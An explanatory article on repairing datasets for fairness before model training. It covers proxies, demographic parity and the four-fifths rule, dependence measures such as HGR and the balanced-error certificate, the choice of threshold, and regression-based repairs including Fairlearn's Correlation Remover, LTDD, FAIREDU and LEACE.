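# Repairing a dataset for fairness while preserving its correlations and distribution

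## What a fairness repair of a dataset has to achieve

Dataset repair changes a dataset's values, weights or records before anyone trains a model on it, to weaken the data's link to a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which decisions should not depend. Lenders, employers and courts use models trained on past records, and these models tend to reproduce any discrimination that shaped the records. A repair tries to break the link while keeping the data's other statistics close to their original values, because a dataset that has lost its averages, spread and relationships between variables is of little use for prediction.

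In the dataset, A is the protected attribute, X is the feature (column) under repair, Z is the set of other features, and Y is the label, the outcome that a model should predict.

### Why deleting the protected column fails

Deleting the protected attribute A and training on everything else, an approach called fairness through unawareness, fails when the remaining columns include proxies, which are features that carry information about A. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose twenty years of loan records contain nothing about skin colour. A model trained on these records learns that people from one postcode often defaulted, and it gives applicants who live there lower scores. If most of the residents belong to one ethnic group, the bank disadvantages that group. Sometimes only a combination of details reveals the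 attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives a person's browsing history as an example.

In *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020) found that deleting the gender column from a dataset barely changed either the accuracy of a model's predictions or the gap between men and women. They trained three kinds of model, with and without that column, on Adult, a set of US census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They also tried a check that French courts have accepted as proof of discrimination, which is to switch the gender on one person's record and see whether the decision changes. The check detected no discrimination, although the gap between the groups was as wide as before.

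The "Relationship" column of the Adult dataset includes the values "Husband" and "Wife". Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, confirmed with a statistical test that these values act as proxies for male and female.

Deleting the proxies as well would close the leak, but proxies often help to predict Y for legitimate reasons. In Californian income data from 2018, Sharma found that the lowest levels of schooling help identify people in the census category "some other race". Removing the schooling column lowered a classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, from 0.896 to 0.887. When Sharma instead adjusted the column to reveal less about race, one type of adjuster kept between 51% and 89% of the column's contribution, keeping less when the adjustment was stronger. The loss from removing this one column is small, but a dataset in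 which most of the useful columns are proxies could lose much more.

### Demographic parity and the four-fifths rule

The purpose of repairing X is to make the decisions based on it fairer. Demographic parity requires decisions to be statistically independent of A, so that every group has the same selection rate. The usual measure of departure from parity is the disparate impact ratio, which is the disadvantaged group's selection rate divided by the advantaged group's. If a firm hires 30% of the men who apply and 18% of the women, the ratio is 0.6.

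A ratio below 0.8 fails the US four-fifths rule, which Besse and colleagues trace to a Californian fair employment commission in 1971. The rule is a rough test for disparate impact, the US legal term for a procedure that looks neutral but produces widely different outcomes for different groups. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) point out in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* that the Supreme Court has resisted any "rigid mathematical formula", and that an employer can excuse a disparity by showing business necessity. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that such fixed cut-offs raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. In a group of ten applicants, for example, one more or one fewer hire changes the selection rate by ten percentage points.

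In the Adult dataset, women have high incomes at 0.36 times the rate of men (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.38). Every model that Besse and colleagues trained on the unmodified data increased this disparity.

Other definitions of fairness compare a model's error rates across groups. When data is repaired before any model exists, there are no errors to compare, so *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017) sets those definitions aside as less relevant. Demographic parity is the more natural target for a repair because it needs only A and the outcome.

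### Adult and COMPAS

Much of the evidence on repair methods comes from two datasets. One of them, Adult, holds 48,842 records with 14 attributes each, from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker prepared it and gave it to a public repository in 1996, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022).

COMPAS is a commercial score that some US courts use to judge a defendant's risk of reoffending. The dataset of the same name comes from the news organisation ProPublica, which in 2016 matched the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests. The dataset's two-year file covers 7,214 people, and the usual task is to predict who reoffended within two years.

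Both have serious faults as benchmarks. Adult's problem is the $50,000 income threshold that sets its labels. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) showed that this threshold fell at the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. The great majority of people in those groups therefore have the same label, and a simple model classifies 92.7% of women correctly, compared with 85% of people overall, which is unusual for a disadvantaged group. Ding and colleagues then rebuilt the data with actual incomes and moved the threshold. Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy significantly more near $25,000 than near $50,000, so a method that loses little accuracy on Adult may do so partly because of the threshold.

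The faults in the COMPAS data start with ProPublica's processing. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had. This error added 998 reoffenders and raised the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, though it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, go further and consider such data poorly suited to benchmarking at all. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) lists biased outcome labels, errors in measuring the protected attribute, and racial bias in the other columns among the concerns Bao et al. raise. These flaws matter a great deal for repair, because a method can meet its specification by removing the correlation with a wrongly recorded A and preserving a biased Y, yet do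 little to help anyone.

Researchers still use both Adult and COMPAS. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) surveyed 33 methods, of which 32 relied on Adult and nine on COMPAS. *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe* (Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues, 2024) describes an emerging consensus against using them without justification, but *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) still names both among the three datasets that fairness studies use most. Results on these datasets are best read as comparisons between methods under fixed conditions, and they provide little evidence about lending or bail.

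### Why change the data and not the model

A developer can also pursue parity during training, usually by constraining the model, or after it. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe a constraint that caps the covariance between A and the model's score. *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* (2025) reports experiments that penalise a neural network whenever its predictions correlate with A beyond a set threshold. After training, an operator can alter the decisions. Besse and colleagues lowered the score that women needed until the disparate impact ratio came close to 0.8. Overall accuracy fell only moderately, but false positives among women clearly increased.

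All of this requires control over the model or its outputs, and separate cut-offs for men and women also require knowing each applicant's sex when the decision is made. A statistical office that publishes records, or a company that hands them to an outside vendor, has no such control and cannot know which models others will train. Waller and colleagues recommend changing the data when one has the training data but not necessarily the model. Calmon and colleagues favour this approach because it does not depend on the choice of algorithm and fits into the process of releasing data.

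Feldman and colleagues considered an auditor who may see an employer's data but not its proprietary algorithm. They proved that if nobody can predict the protected attribute A from the other columns with low enough error, no decision rule that uses only those columns can have disparate impact. A repair that met this standard would prevent disparate impact even in future models that use only the repaired columns, which adjusting a particular model cannot do.

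Waller and colleagues report the complaint that repairing a dataset is intrusive because it alters the records. Vidal and Ferry hold that intervening in training generally gives the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy, so a developer who controls the model has a reason to intervene there rather than in the data.

The idea of repairing data dates from around 2010, when Kamiran, Calders and others proposed changing the labels of selected records or giving records unequal weights. In 2014 Feldman and colleagues repaired the features instead of the labels, moving each group's values onto a common distribution. Calmon and colleagues later formulated the whole task as a single optimisation problem.

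### The task as an optimisation

Stating that problem takes a few standard quantities. The mean of a column is the sum of its values divided by their number. The variance is the average squared distance of the values from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, puts that spread back into the column's own units. Covariance is the average product of two columns' deviations from their means, and it is positive when high values in one tend to go with high values in the other. Correlation divides the covariance by both standard deviations, which confines it to the range from −1 to 1:

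corr(X, A) = cov(X, A) / (sd(X) · sd(A))

Autocorrelation is the correlation between a column recorded over time and a copy of itself shifted by a fixed number of steps. A household's monthly electricity use has a high autocorrelation at twelve months if each month's use resembles that of the same month a year earlier.

Write X′ for the repaired version of X. The task is then to choose the X′ that

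- minimises D(X, X′)
- subject to |corr(X′, A)| ≤ τ
- and |sₖ(X′) − sₖ(X)| ≤ εₖ for every statistic sₖ worth preserving.

The distortion D is the distance between the original and repaired data, for instance the average squared change per record. The threshold τ (tau) is the largest absolute correlation with A that the repair may leave. Each preservation constraint in the last line limits how much one statistic may change, which can be the mean of X, its variance, its autocorrelation, or its correlation with Y or with a column of Z. Correlation measures only linear association, so an X′ that satisfies the second line can still reveal something about A.

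Calmon and colleagues use a more general form. They minimise the difference between the original and repaired joint distributions of features and label, while limiting both the dependence of the label on A and the expected change to each individual's record. Without the last limit, one could replace every person's record with a random draw from the whole population. This would preserve the overall distribution and remove the link to A, but no record would describe the person it belongs to. Other methods solve a similar problem for a different unknown. FairWASP, which Vidal and Ferry review, leaves every value unchanged and searches for whole-number weights that keep the data as close as possible to the original under a demographic parity constraint.

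### A running example

For example, a credit score X might have an overall mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The data contain two equally sized groups of people, with mean scores of 55 and 45.

With only two groups, the correlation has a simple form. Let A be 1 for members of the first group and 0 for everyone else, let p be the first group's share, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the two group means. The mean of A is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The mean of X is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀, and the mean of the product XA is pμ₁, since the product is zero outside the first group. Covariance equals the mean of the product minus the product of the means:

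cov(X, A) = pμ₁ − p(pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the identity

corr(X, A) = (μ₁ − μ₀) · √(p(1 − p)) / sd(X)

For the credit score, the correlation is 10 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.5. The correlation depends on the group's share as well as the gap. If the first group made up only a tenth of the people, the same gap and standard deviation would give a correlation of 0.3.

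The score's variance of 100 splits into two parts. The between-group part comes from the difference between the group means and equals p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)², here 0.25 × 100 = 25. The within-group part is the spread of people around their own group's mean and accounts for the remaining 75. Squaring the identity shows that the between-group share of the variance equals the squared correlation, here 25/100 = 0.5².

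With a target of τ = 0.1, the between-group part may be at most 1% of the total variance. If the repair also has to keep the standard deviation at 10, the between-group variance must fall from 25 to at most 1. The gap between the means must then shrink from 10 points to at most 2, for example with means of 51 and 49. The within-group variance must rise from 75 to at least 99, which spreads people further apart within their own groups. Keeping the total variance at 100 and the within-group variance at 75 would leave the correlation at 0.5, so no dataset can meet both of those demands and the target.

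How much meeting the target changes lending decisions depends on the lender's cutoff score. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the lender approves everyone above 50. Before the repair, it approves 72% of one group and 28% of the other, a disparate impact ratio of 0.39. After the repair, it approves 54% and 46%, and the ratio of 0.85 passes the four-fifths rule. With the same repaired data, a lender that approves only scores above 60 would accept 18% and 13%, and the ratio of 0.74 would fail the rule.

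## Measuring the link to a protected attribute and choosing a threshold

The lender in the running example passes the four-fifths rule with a cutoff of 50 and fails it with a cutoff of 60, although the correlation between score and group is 0.1 in both cases. A limit on correlation therefore controls decisions only indirectly. How well it controls them depends on the measure of dependence, the value of τ, the share of people selected and the sizes of the groups.

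### Pearson correlation and the phi coefficient

The formulas so far use the Pearson correlation. With two groups, it is zero whenever the group means are equal, however much the groups differ in other ways.

Suppose that two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with a mean of 50. The standard deviation is 5 in the narrow group and 15 in the wide group. The correlation between score and group is zero. If a lender approves the top tenth of all applicants, the cutoff is about 62.9. About 19.5% of the wide group score above it, compared with 0.5% of the narrow group, so the wide group fills more than 97% of the places and the disparate impact ratio is about 0.03. If the lender instead rejects only the bottom tenth, the wide group is at a disadvantage, with an approval rate of 80.5% against 99.5% for the narrow group.

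Huang (2022) notes in *Reduce model unfairness with maximal correlation based fairness optimization* that Pearson correlation can disprove independence but not prove it. The *Preprocessing* guide for Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, gives a similar warning and recommends removing correlations mainly for linear models and close relatives such as logistic regression. Even for a linear model, the protection is partial. If every input has zero correlation with A, so does the model's score, but a cutoff that turns the score into a decision can still produce a disparity, as it does for the lender above, whose score is also linear.

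When both variables are binary, such as group and approval, the Pearson correlation is known as the phi coefficient. Let a and c be the shares of all applicants who are disadvantaged and rejected, and disadvantaged and selected, and let b and d be the same shares for the advantaged group. Then

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

If φ is zero for two binary variables, they are independent, because they can only depend on each other through a difference in rates. Some reweighting methods tune φ directly, but φ does not determine the disparate impact ratio. If equal numbers of men and women apply to a firm that hires 30% of the men and 18% of the women, φ is 0.14 and the ratio is 0.6. If the firm instead hires 80% of the men and 68% of the women, φ is still 0.14, but the ratio is 0.85.

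### Mutual information and maximal correlation

Mutual information measures how much a person's value of X reduces uncertainty about A, on average:

I(X; A) = Σ P(x, a) · log₂ [P(x, a) / (P(x)P(a))]

The sum covers every combination of values and becomes an integral for continuous features. The result, measured in bits, is zero only if X and A are independent, and it cannot exceed one bit when there are two equally large groups. In the running example, the original credit score carries about 0.2 bits of information about the group, and the repaired score carries about 0.007. Mutual information shrinks roughly with the square of the correlation, so weak links look tiny on this scale. It is also hard to convert into selection rates. Developers can still use it as a penalty in training, and *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares it with other penalties.

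The Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation keeps the scale of an ordinary correlation while allowing for curved relationships. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) traces it to work by Hirschfeld in 1935. It is the highest Pearson correlation that any transformation of the two variables can produce:

HGR(X, A) = sup corr(f(X), g(A)), over all functions f and g with finite, non-zero variance

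HGR lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 only if the variables are independent, and 1 if either is a function of the other. In the example of the narrow and wide groups, defining f(X) as the distance of a score from 50 turns the difference in spread into a difference in means, and f(X) has a correlation of 0.51 with the group. The best possible f raises the correlation to 0.56, so the feature has a substantial HGR even though its Pearson correlation with the group is 0.

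With only two groups, the choice of g doesn't matter, because g can only relabel them. The best f(x) is then the share of people with score x who belong to a given group, so HGR is the correlation between A and the best prediction of A from X. An attribute with many values, such as age, requires a search for both functions. Huang uses the alternating conditional expectation algorithm. It starts from a standardised copy of A, sets f(x) to the average of g(A) among records with that x, rescales f to a variance of 1, updates g in the same way, and repeats until the correlation stops rising. *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (Grari, Ruf and colleagues, 2019) instead trains neural networks to find f and g.

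The choice of measure may affect accuracy. *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) penalised logistic regression models for dependence on the protected attribute on three datasets, including Adult. At a given level of fairness, the HGR penalty reduced accuracy less than a penalty on Pearson correlation did. The experiment constrained models during training, so it is only indirect evidence about repaired data.

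### Predicting the protected attribute

A more practical test is to train a classifier to predict A from the features. Accuracy is a poor score for this classifier, because always predicting "white" is 90% accurate in a dataset that is 90% white. Feldman and colleagues use the balanced error rate (BER), the average of the classifier's error rates in the two groups. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 0. In the example of the narrow and wide groups, a classifier that assigns everyone within 7.9 points of 50 to the narrow group misclassifies 12% of the narrow group and 40% of the wide group, so its BER is 0.26.

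Their theorem links this error to the four-fifths rule. Let β be the disadvantaged group's selection rate, the share of its members who get the job or loan. The data allow a decision rule with disparate impact if and only if some classifier can predict A with a balanced error rate of at most 1/2 − β/8.

The proof treats a decision as a guess about A. Guess "advantaged" for everyone selected and "disadvantaged" for everyone rejected. If the advantaged group's selection rate is π, this guess is wrong for a share β of the disadvantaged group and a share 1 − π of the advantaged group, so

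BER = (β + 1 − π)/2 = 1/2 − (π − β)/2

Disparate impact means that β/π is at most 0.8, so π is at least 1.25β and the gap π − β is at least β/4. Substituting this gap gives a BER of at most 1/2 − β/8. Conversely, selecting the people a classifier labels advantaged produces disparate impact if the classifier's BER is at most 1/2 − β/8, where β is now the disadvantaged group's selection rate under this rule. The gap in selection rates is then at least β/4, so the ratio is at most 0.8.

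To certify a dataset with the theorem, an auditor trains a classifier to predict A from all the remaining columns, takes β from the recorded decisions, and checks that the classifier's error exceeds 1/2 − β/8. If β is uncertain, the lowest plausible value gives the most cautious test. Feldman and colleagues ran this test on 21 versions each of Adult, a German credit dataset and the results of a firefighters' promotion exam, most of them partly or fully repaired. None of the versions that passed showed disparate impact with any of the three types of classifier they used.

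The certificate covers only some decision rules, because β is a property of the rule and not of the data. In the running example, no classifier can predict the group from the repaired score with a balanced error rate below 0.46, which equals 1/2 − β/8 when β is 0.32. The certificate therefore covers lenders who approve more than 32% of the disadvantaged group, but not a lender who approves 17%.

As β approaches 0, the bound approaches 0.5, the error rate of random guessing, so the theorem becomes uninformative. A firm that hires 2% of men and 1% of women has a disparate impact ratio of 0.5, yet its decisions predict sex barely better than guessing, with a balanced error rate of 0.495. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group without hiring them, which lowers β and makes discrimination harder to detect.

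The certificate also assumes the best possible classifier, since a weak one may fail to predict A from data that reveal it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (2025) shows that the choice of classifier can greatly affect the measurement. On synthetic data, independence scores from two classifiers of the same type had a correlation of −0.35. Capping the predicted probabilities at 0.99 raised the correlation to 0.95, so a few extreme predictions had caused most of the disagreement.

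### What a threshold of 0.1 buys

With τ = 0.1 and group means of 51 and 49, a lender who selects the top half of applicants by repaired credit score has a selection-rate ratio of 0.85. If the lender selects only the top fifth, the cutoff rises to 58.4, which is 0.75 within-group standard deviations (√99, or about 9.95 points) above the higher mean and 0.95 above the lower one. The lender then approves 22.8% of the higher-scoring group and 17.2% of the other, a ratio of 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. The ratio drops below 0.8 when the lender selects less than about 32% of applicants.

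These figures rely on normal distributions, and the example of the narrow and wide groups shows how much worse the ratio can be at an even lower Pearson correlation. A limit on HGR gives a guarantee for any distribution. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, prove that no function of X has a higher HGR with A than X itself. (They use the result to argue that repairing X is often stricter than a particular model needs.) A decision based on X is a function of X, so its φ cannot exceed the HGR either. Let q be the overall share of people selected and p the first group's share of the population. Applying the identity for two-group correlation to the decision instead of the score gives

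|π₁ − π₀| ≤ τ · √(q(1 − q)) / √(p(1 − p))

where π₁ and π₀ are the two selection rates. The table gives the results for two equally large groups.

| Share selected | Ratio for normal groups, correlation 0.1 | Lowest possible ratio, HGR 0.1 | Highest correlation at which normal groups reach a ratio of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.138 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.079 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.063 |
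| 1% | 0.58 | below 0.01 | 0.042 |

A threshold of 0.1 is adequate for a lender who approves half of all applicants but far too loose for an employer who hires one in a hundred.

The threshold τ is looser still when group sizes are unequal, and it protects the smallest groups least. If the disadvantaged group makes up a tenth of the population, a correlation of 0.1 allows a gap of 3.3 points between the means, compared with 2 points for groups of equal size. The disadvantaged group's selection rate is then 0.74 times the other group's when the lender selects the top half, and 0.60 times when it selects the top fifth.

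### Sampling error

Even if X and A are unrelated in the population, their correlation in a dataset will rarely be zero. With n records, it varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For 100 records this is 0.1, so the correlation would exceed a threshold of 0.1 in about a third of such datasets. With 400 records, it would do so in about one in twenty.

Chance is a bigger problem for mutual information and HGR, because random differences between groups can only push them up from zero. If 100 people have scores unrelated to their group, and the scores are sorted into ten bands, the measured HGR will typically be about 0.3. The mutual information will be about 0.065 bits, nine times that of the repaired credit score. If no two people share a score and f can be any function, some f reproduces A perfectly and the measured HGR is 1. Estimators therefore have to restrict f, and the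 estimate depends on the restriction.

In a dataset with a small minority, the correlation can look more precise than it is. If 20 of 1,000 people belong to the minority, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.03. But the gap between the mean scores has a standard error of 2.3 points, and a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a gap of 7.1 points. Reporting only the correlation leaves out both figures, so anyone checking a repair should also look at the gap and the group sizes.

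Selection rates in small groups are just as noisy, which is one of Ferrara's objections to fixed cut-offs. The four-fifths rule, as written in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), allows for this, so a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. A ratio above 0.8 may still count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. For example, a firm that hires 50% of 10,000 male applicants and 42% of 10,000 female applicants has a ratio of 0.84, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

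### Many columns and several attributes

A threshold for each column does not limit how well the columns together predict A. Suppose that two columns record the results of separate coin flips, and that A is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Each column is independent of A, with a correlation, mutual information and HGR of zero, but together they determine A completely. Huang's method targets the column with the highest maximal correlation with A, so it would not identify either column as a target.

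Weak links also add up in less contrived cases. Suppose A splits the data into two equally large groups, and 25 columns each have a correlation of 0.1 with A and are normal and independent of one another within each group. Their sum has a correlation of 0.45 with A, close to the 0.5 of the unrepaired credit score. A classifier that uses all 25 columns reaches a balanced error rate of 0.31, and one that uses 100 such columns reaches 0.16. Real columns usually carry overlapping information, so their links add up more slowly. Feldman and colleagues' certificate avoids the problem because the auditor's classifier uses every column at once.

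Protected attributes also need to be measured in combination. Suppose a firm hires 20% of white men, 40% of white women, 40% of non-white men and 20% of non-white women, with equal numbers of applicants in each group. Men and women both have a hiring rate of 30%, as do white and non-white applicants, yet the rate for non-white women is half that for white women. Scarone (2026), in *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle*, measures each combination separately. In the Adult dataset, non-white women have 70% fewer high incomes than they would at the overall rate. Splitting groups this way makes each one smaller, which increases the sampling error.

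### Whether any cutoff has a justification

None of these works justifies a particular value of τ. Huang argues that the fixed range of HGR makes an absolute threshold possible, but the range does not determine where the threshold should lie. Fairlearn lets the user choose how much correlation to remove. Scarone also leaves the tolerance to the user, and plots the smallest number of changes to the dataset that each tolerance requires. Scarone considers regulations such as the EU AI Act to set a threshold implicitly, and the curve shows how many changes are needed to meet it.

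*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that there is a natural stopping point beyond which further fairness sacrifices much more predictive signal. It considers features whose distribution is the same in both groups among people with the same outcome Y. The dependence of such features on A is at least the difference between the groups' base rates (the share of each group with a positive outcome) multiplied by the predictive signal. Halving the permitted dependence therefore halves the maximum signal the features can keep, so the trade-off is a straight line, with no bend at which to set τ.

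The remaining option is to work backwards from a target for decisions, as in the last column of the table. The usual target is the four-fifths rule, which is itself a convention. According to a digest of rulings from the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development, failing the rule creates no presumption of discrimination, and more reliable statistical tests exist.

The rule's official standing in the United States is also in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the federal guidelines containing the rule are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. The guidelines were still in effect at the time, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, one of the agencies that issued them, planned to rescind its interpretive portions,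 with final action projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that employers would still face lawsuits because the opinion neither amends the employment discrimination statute nor eliminates private and state-law claims.

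## Subtracting group differences by regression

The most direct way to bring a correlation below τ is to estimate how much X differs between groups on average and subtract that difference from each record. Ordinary linear regression does both, and several repair methods build on it.

### The Correlation Remover

Fairlearn offers a tool of this kind called the Correlation Remover. For one feature and one protected attribute, it works as follows:

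1. Centre A by subtracting its mean Ā from every value.
2. Regress X on the centred A. The slope is b = cov(X, A) / var(A), which for two groups coded 0 and 1 equals the gap between their means, μ₁ − μ₀.
3. Subtract the predicted group difference from each record and keep the residual, R = X − b(A − Ā).
4. Blend the residual with the original, X′ = αR + (1 − α)X, and drop the column A.

In the running example, the gap is 10 points and the centred A is 0.5 for one group and −0.5 for the other. Full removal (α = 1) therefore subtracts 5 points from everyone in the first group and adds 5 to everyone in the second, so both groups then have a mean of 50.

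Of all versions of X that have zero covariance with A, the residual is the closest to X in total squared distance. By Lagrange's method, the closest version must have the form x′ = x − λ(a − Ā) for some constant λ. Its covariance with A is cov(X, A) − λ·var(A), which is zero only if λ = b. The average squared change is r²·var(X), where r is the original correlation between X and A. For the credit score this is 25, the same as the between-group variance.

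### Partial removal

Steps 3 and 4 combine into X′ = X − αb(A − Ā). This multiplies the gap between the groups by 1 − α and leaves the spread within each group alone. If X had variance σ², the between-group part falls from r²σ² to (1 − α)²r²σ², while the within-group part stays at (1 − r²)σ². The squared correlation is the between-group share of the variance, so

corr(X′, A) = (1 − α)r / √(1 − r² + (1 − α)²r²)

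The denominator is less than 1, so the correlation falls more slowly than the gap. With α = 0.5, the credit score's gap halves to 5 points, but the correlation only falls from 0.5 to 0.28. With α = 0.8, the gap is 2 points, which would be small enough for a correlation of 0.1 if the standard deviation were still 10. It has shrunk as well, and the correlation is 0.115. Solving the formula for α gives the strength that a target requires:

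α = 1 − (τ/|r|) · √((1 − r²)/(1 − τ²))

For r = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, α is 1 − 0.2 × √(0.75/0.99), or about 0.83. The group means become 50.87 and 49.13.

Fairlearn sets α to 1 by default and applies the same α to every column. The column most strongly correlated with A therefore determines α for all of them. Reducing a column's correlation from 0.9 to 0.1 takes an α of 0.95, which would lower the credit score's correlation to 0.03, below the target. Running the tool separately on each column avoids this.

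### What the subtraction preserves and what it changes

The centred A averages zero, so the overall mean stays at 50. Everyone in a group moves by the same amount, which preserves differences and rankings within the group, but rankings across groups can reverse. After full removal, someone from the first group with a score of 52 drops to 47, and someone from the second group with 48 rises to 53. This reversal corrects an injustice if the original gap came from biased scoring, but it introduces an error if the gap reflected a real difference in ability to repay.

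Full removal lowers the overall variance from 100 to 75 because it eliminates the between-group part. Restoring the overall variance means spreading scores out within each group, which takes a method with an explicit variance constraint. If scores are normal within each group, a lender with a fixed cutoff of 60 accepts 16% of all applicants before the repair and 12% after it.

Correlations between features change too. If full removal is applied to both X and another feature Z, their new correlation is the partial correlation given A:

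corr(X′, Z′) = (r_XZ − r_XA·r_ZA) / √((1 − r_XA²)(1 − r_ZA²))

Suppose credit score and income each have a correlation of 0.5 with the group. If their correlation with each other is 0.6, the repair reduces it to 0.47. A correlation of 0.25 falls to zero, since the group accounted for all of it. A correlation of zero becomes −0.33, so the repair can create a correlation. The repair leaves the label Y unchanged, and the correlation between X′ and Y is (r_XY − r_XA·r_YA) / √(1 − r_XA²). If the credit score has a correlation of 0.4 with repayment, and repayment has a correlation of 0.3 with the group, the score's correlation with repayment drops to 0.29.

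Fairlearn demonstrates the tool on hospital records of diabetes patients, removing the correlation between African American race and three columns, including time in hospital and Medicare coverage. The correlations among the other columns remain. But these columns had little correlation with race before the repair, so the product r_XA·r_ZA was tiny, and the example does not show how the tool affects strong proxies.

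### LTDD

Software engineers developed a similar repair by treating unfairness as a bug in the training data. Li, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Training data debugging for the fairness of machine learning software*, introduced Linear-regression based Training Data Debugging (LTDD), which identifies the biased features and removes only the biased part of each. In tests on nine datasets with three types of classifier, LTDD improved fairness more than four other methods did, with comparable or less damage to performance.

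*FAIREDU* (Pham, Do and colleagues, 2024) extends LTDD to several protected attributes at once. It regresses each feature on all the protected attributes and uses a Wald test to check whether the slopes differ from zero. If the p-value is below 0.05, it subtracts the fitted value from the feature. It then drops the protected attributes, trains the model, and makes the same subtraction in the test data. Unlike the Correlation Remover, it also subtracts the regression's intercept, so the credit score would end up with a mean of 0 instead of 50. This shift makes little difference to most models, but it would matter to a statistical office that wants to publish the column.

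The significance test sets a minimum correlation for repair, which is lower for larger datasets. With one attribute and the roughly 41,500 Adult records in the training split, a correlation of about 0.01 is enough to trigger a repair. In a student performance dataset with 395 records in all, the correlation has to exceed about 0.1.

Pham and colleagues report the gap in selection rates between groups before and after each repair:

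| Dataset and attribute | Unrepaired | LTDD | FAIREDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 0.090 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Adult, sex | 0.166 | 0.027 | 0.019 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.204 | 0.062 | 0.028 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.261 | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| Credit card default, sex | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Student performance | 0.071 | 0.070 | 0.076 |

LTDD closed most of the gap in all but the student data, where the small sample may have kept many features from reaching significance. For sex in the Adult dataset, the disparate impact ratio was 0.85 away from 1 before LTDD and 0.21 away after, slightly more than the 0.2 the four-fifths rule allows.

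Pham and colleagues present FAIREDU as a remedy for intersectional bias, but its regression has a separate term for each attribute and none for their combinations. A feature can be high for white women and non-white men and low for everyone else, like the hiring rates in the earlier example. If the four groups are equally large, the feature's slopes on sex and race are both zero, so the method leaves it unchanged. Giving each combination its own column in the regression would solve this.

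### LEACE

The Correlation Remover and LTDD need A for every record, including those of future applicants. A lender would have to ask each applicant's group and then add or deduct points accordingly. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which needs A only when fitting the repair and then transforms new records using their features alone. The method is mainly used on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents a text, but it can be applied to any set of numerical columns.

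The goal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of A can do better than a constant guess under any convex loss function. Belrose and colleagues proved that this holds exactly when every group has the same mean on every feature, or equivalently when every feature has zero covariance with A. The proof that equal means are sufficient is short. With a convex loss, a predictor's average loss within a group is at least the loss at its average prediction for that group. A linear predictor's average prediction for a group is its prediction at the group's mean. If all groups have the same mean, this prediction is the same for every group, so using it as a constant guess does at least as well.

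Many linear transformations achieve this, and LEACE is the one with the smallest average squared change. It first rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated with one another and have equal variance, a step called whitening. It then removes the direction that correlates with A and reverses the rescaling. With two groups, this amounts to a regression. Let Â be the best linear prediction of A from all the features, and let c be the covariance of a feature with A. LEACE replaces each value x with

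x′ = x − c(Â − Ā) / var(Â)

This is the Correlation Remover at α = 1 with the true A replaced by its prediction, Â. The substitution works because the error in Â is uncorrelated with the features.

In a small example by Belrose and colleagues, A and a first feature are independent, and each takes the values −1 and 1 with equal probability. A second feature is their sum. Setting the second feature to zero removes all information about A and produces an average squared change of 2. LEACE keeps the part of the second feature that is unrelated to A. That part equals the first feature, so LEACE replaces the second feature with the first, and the average squared change is only 1.

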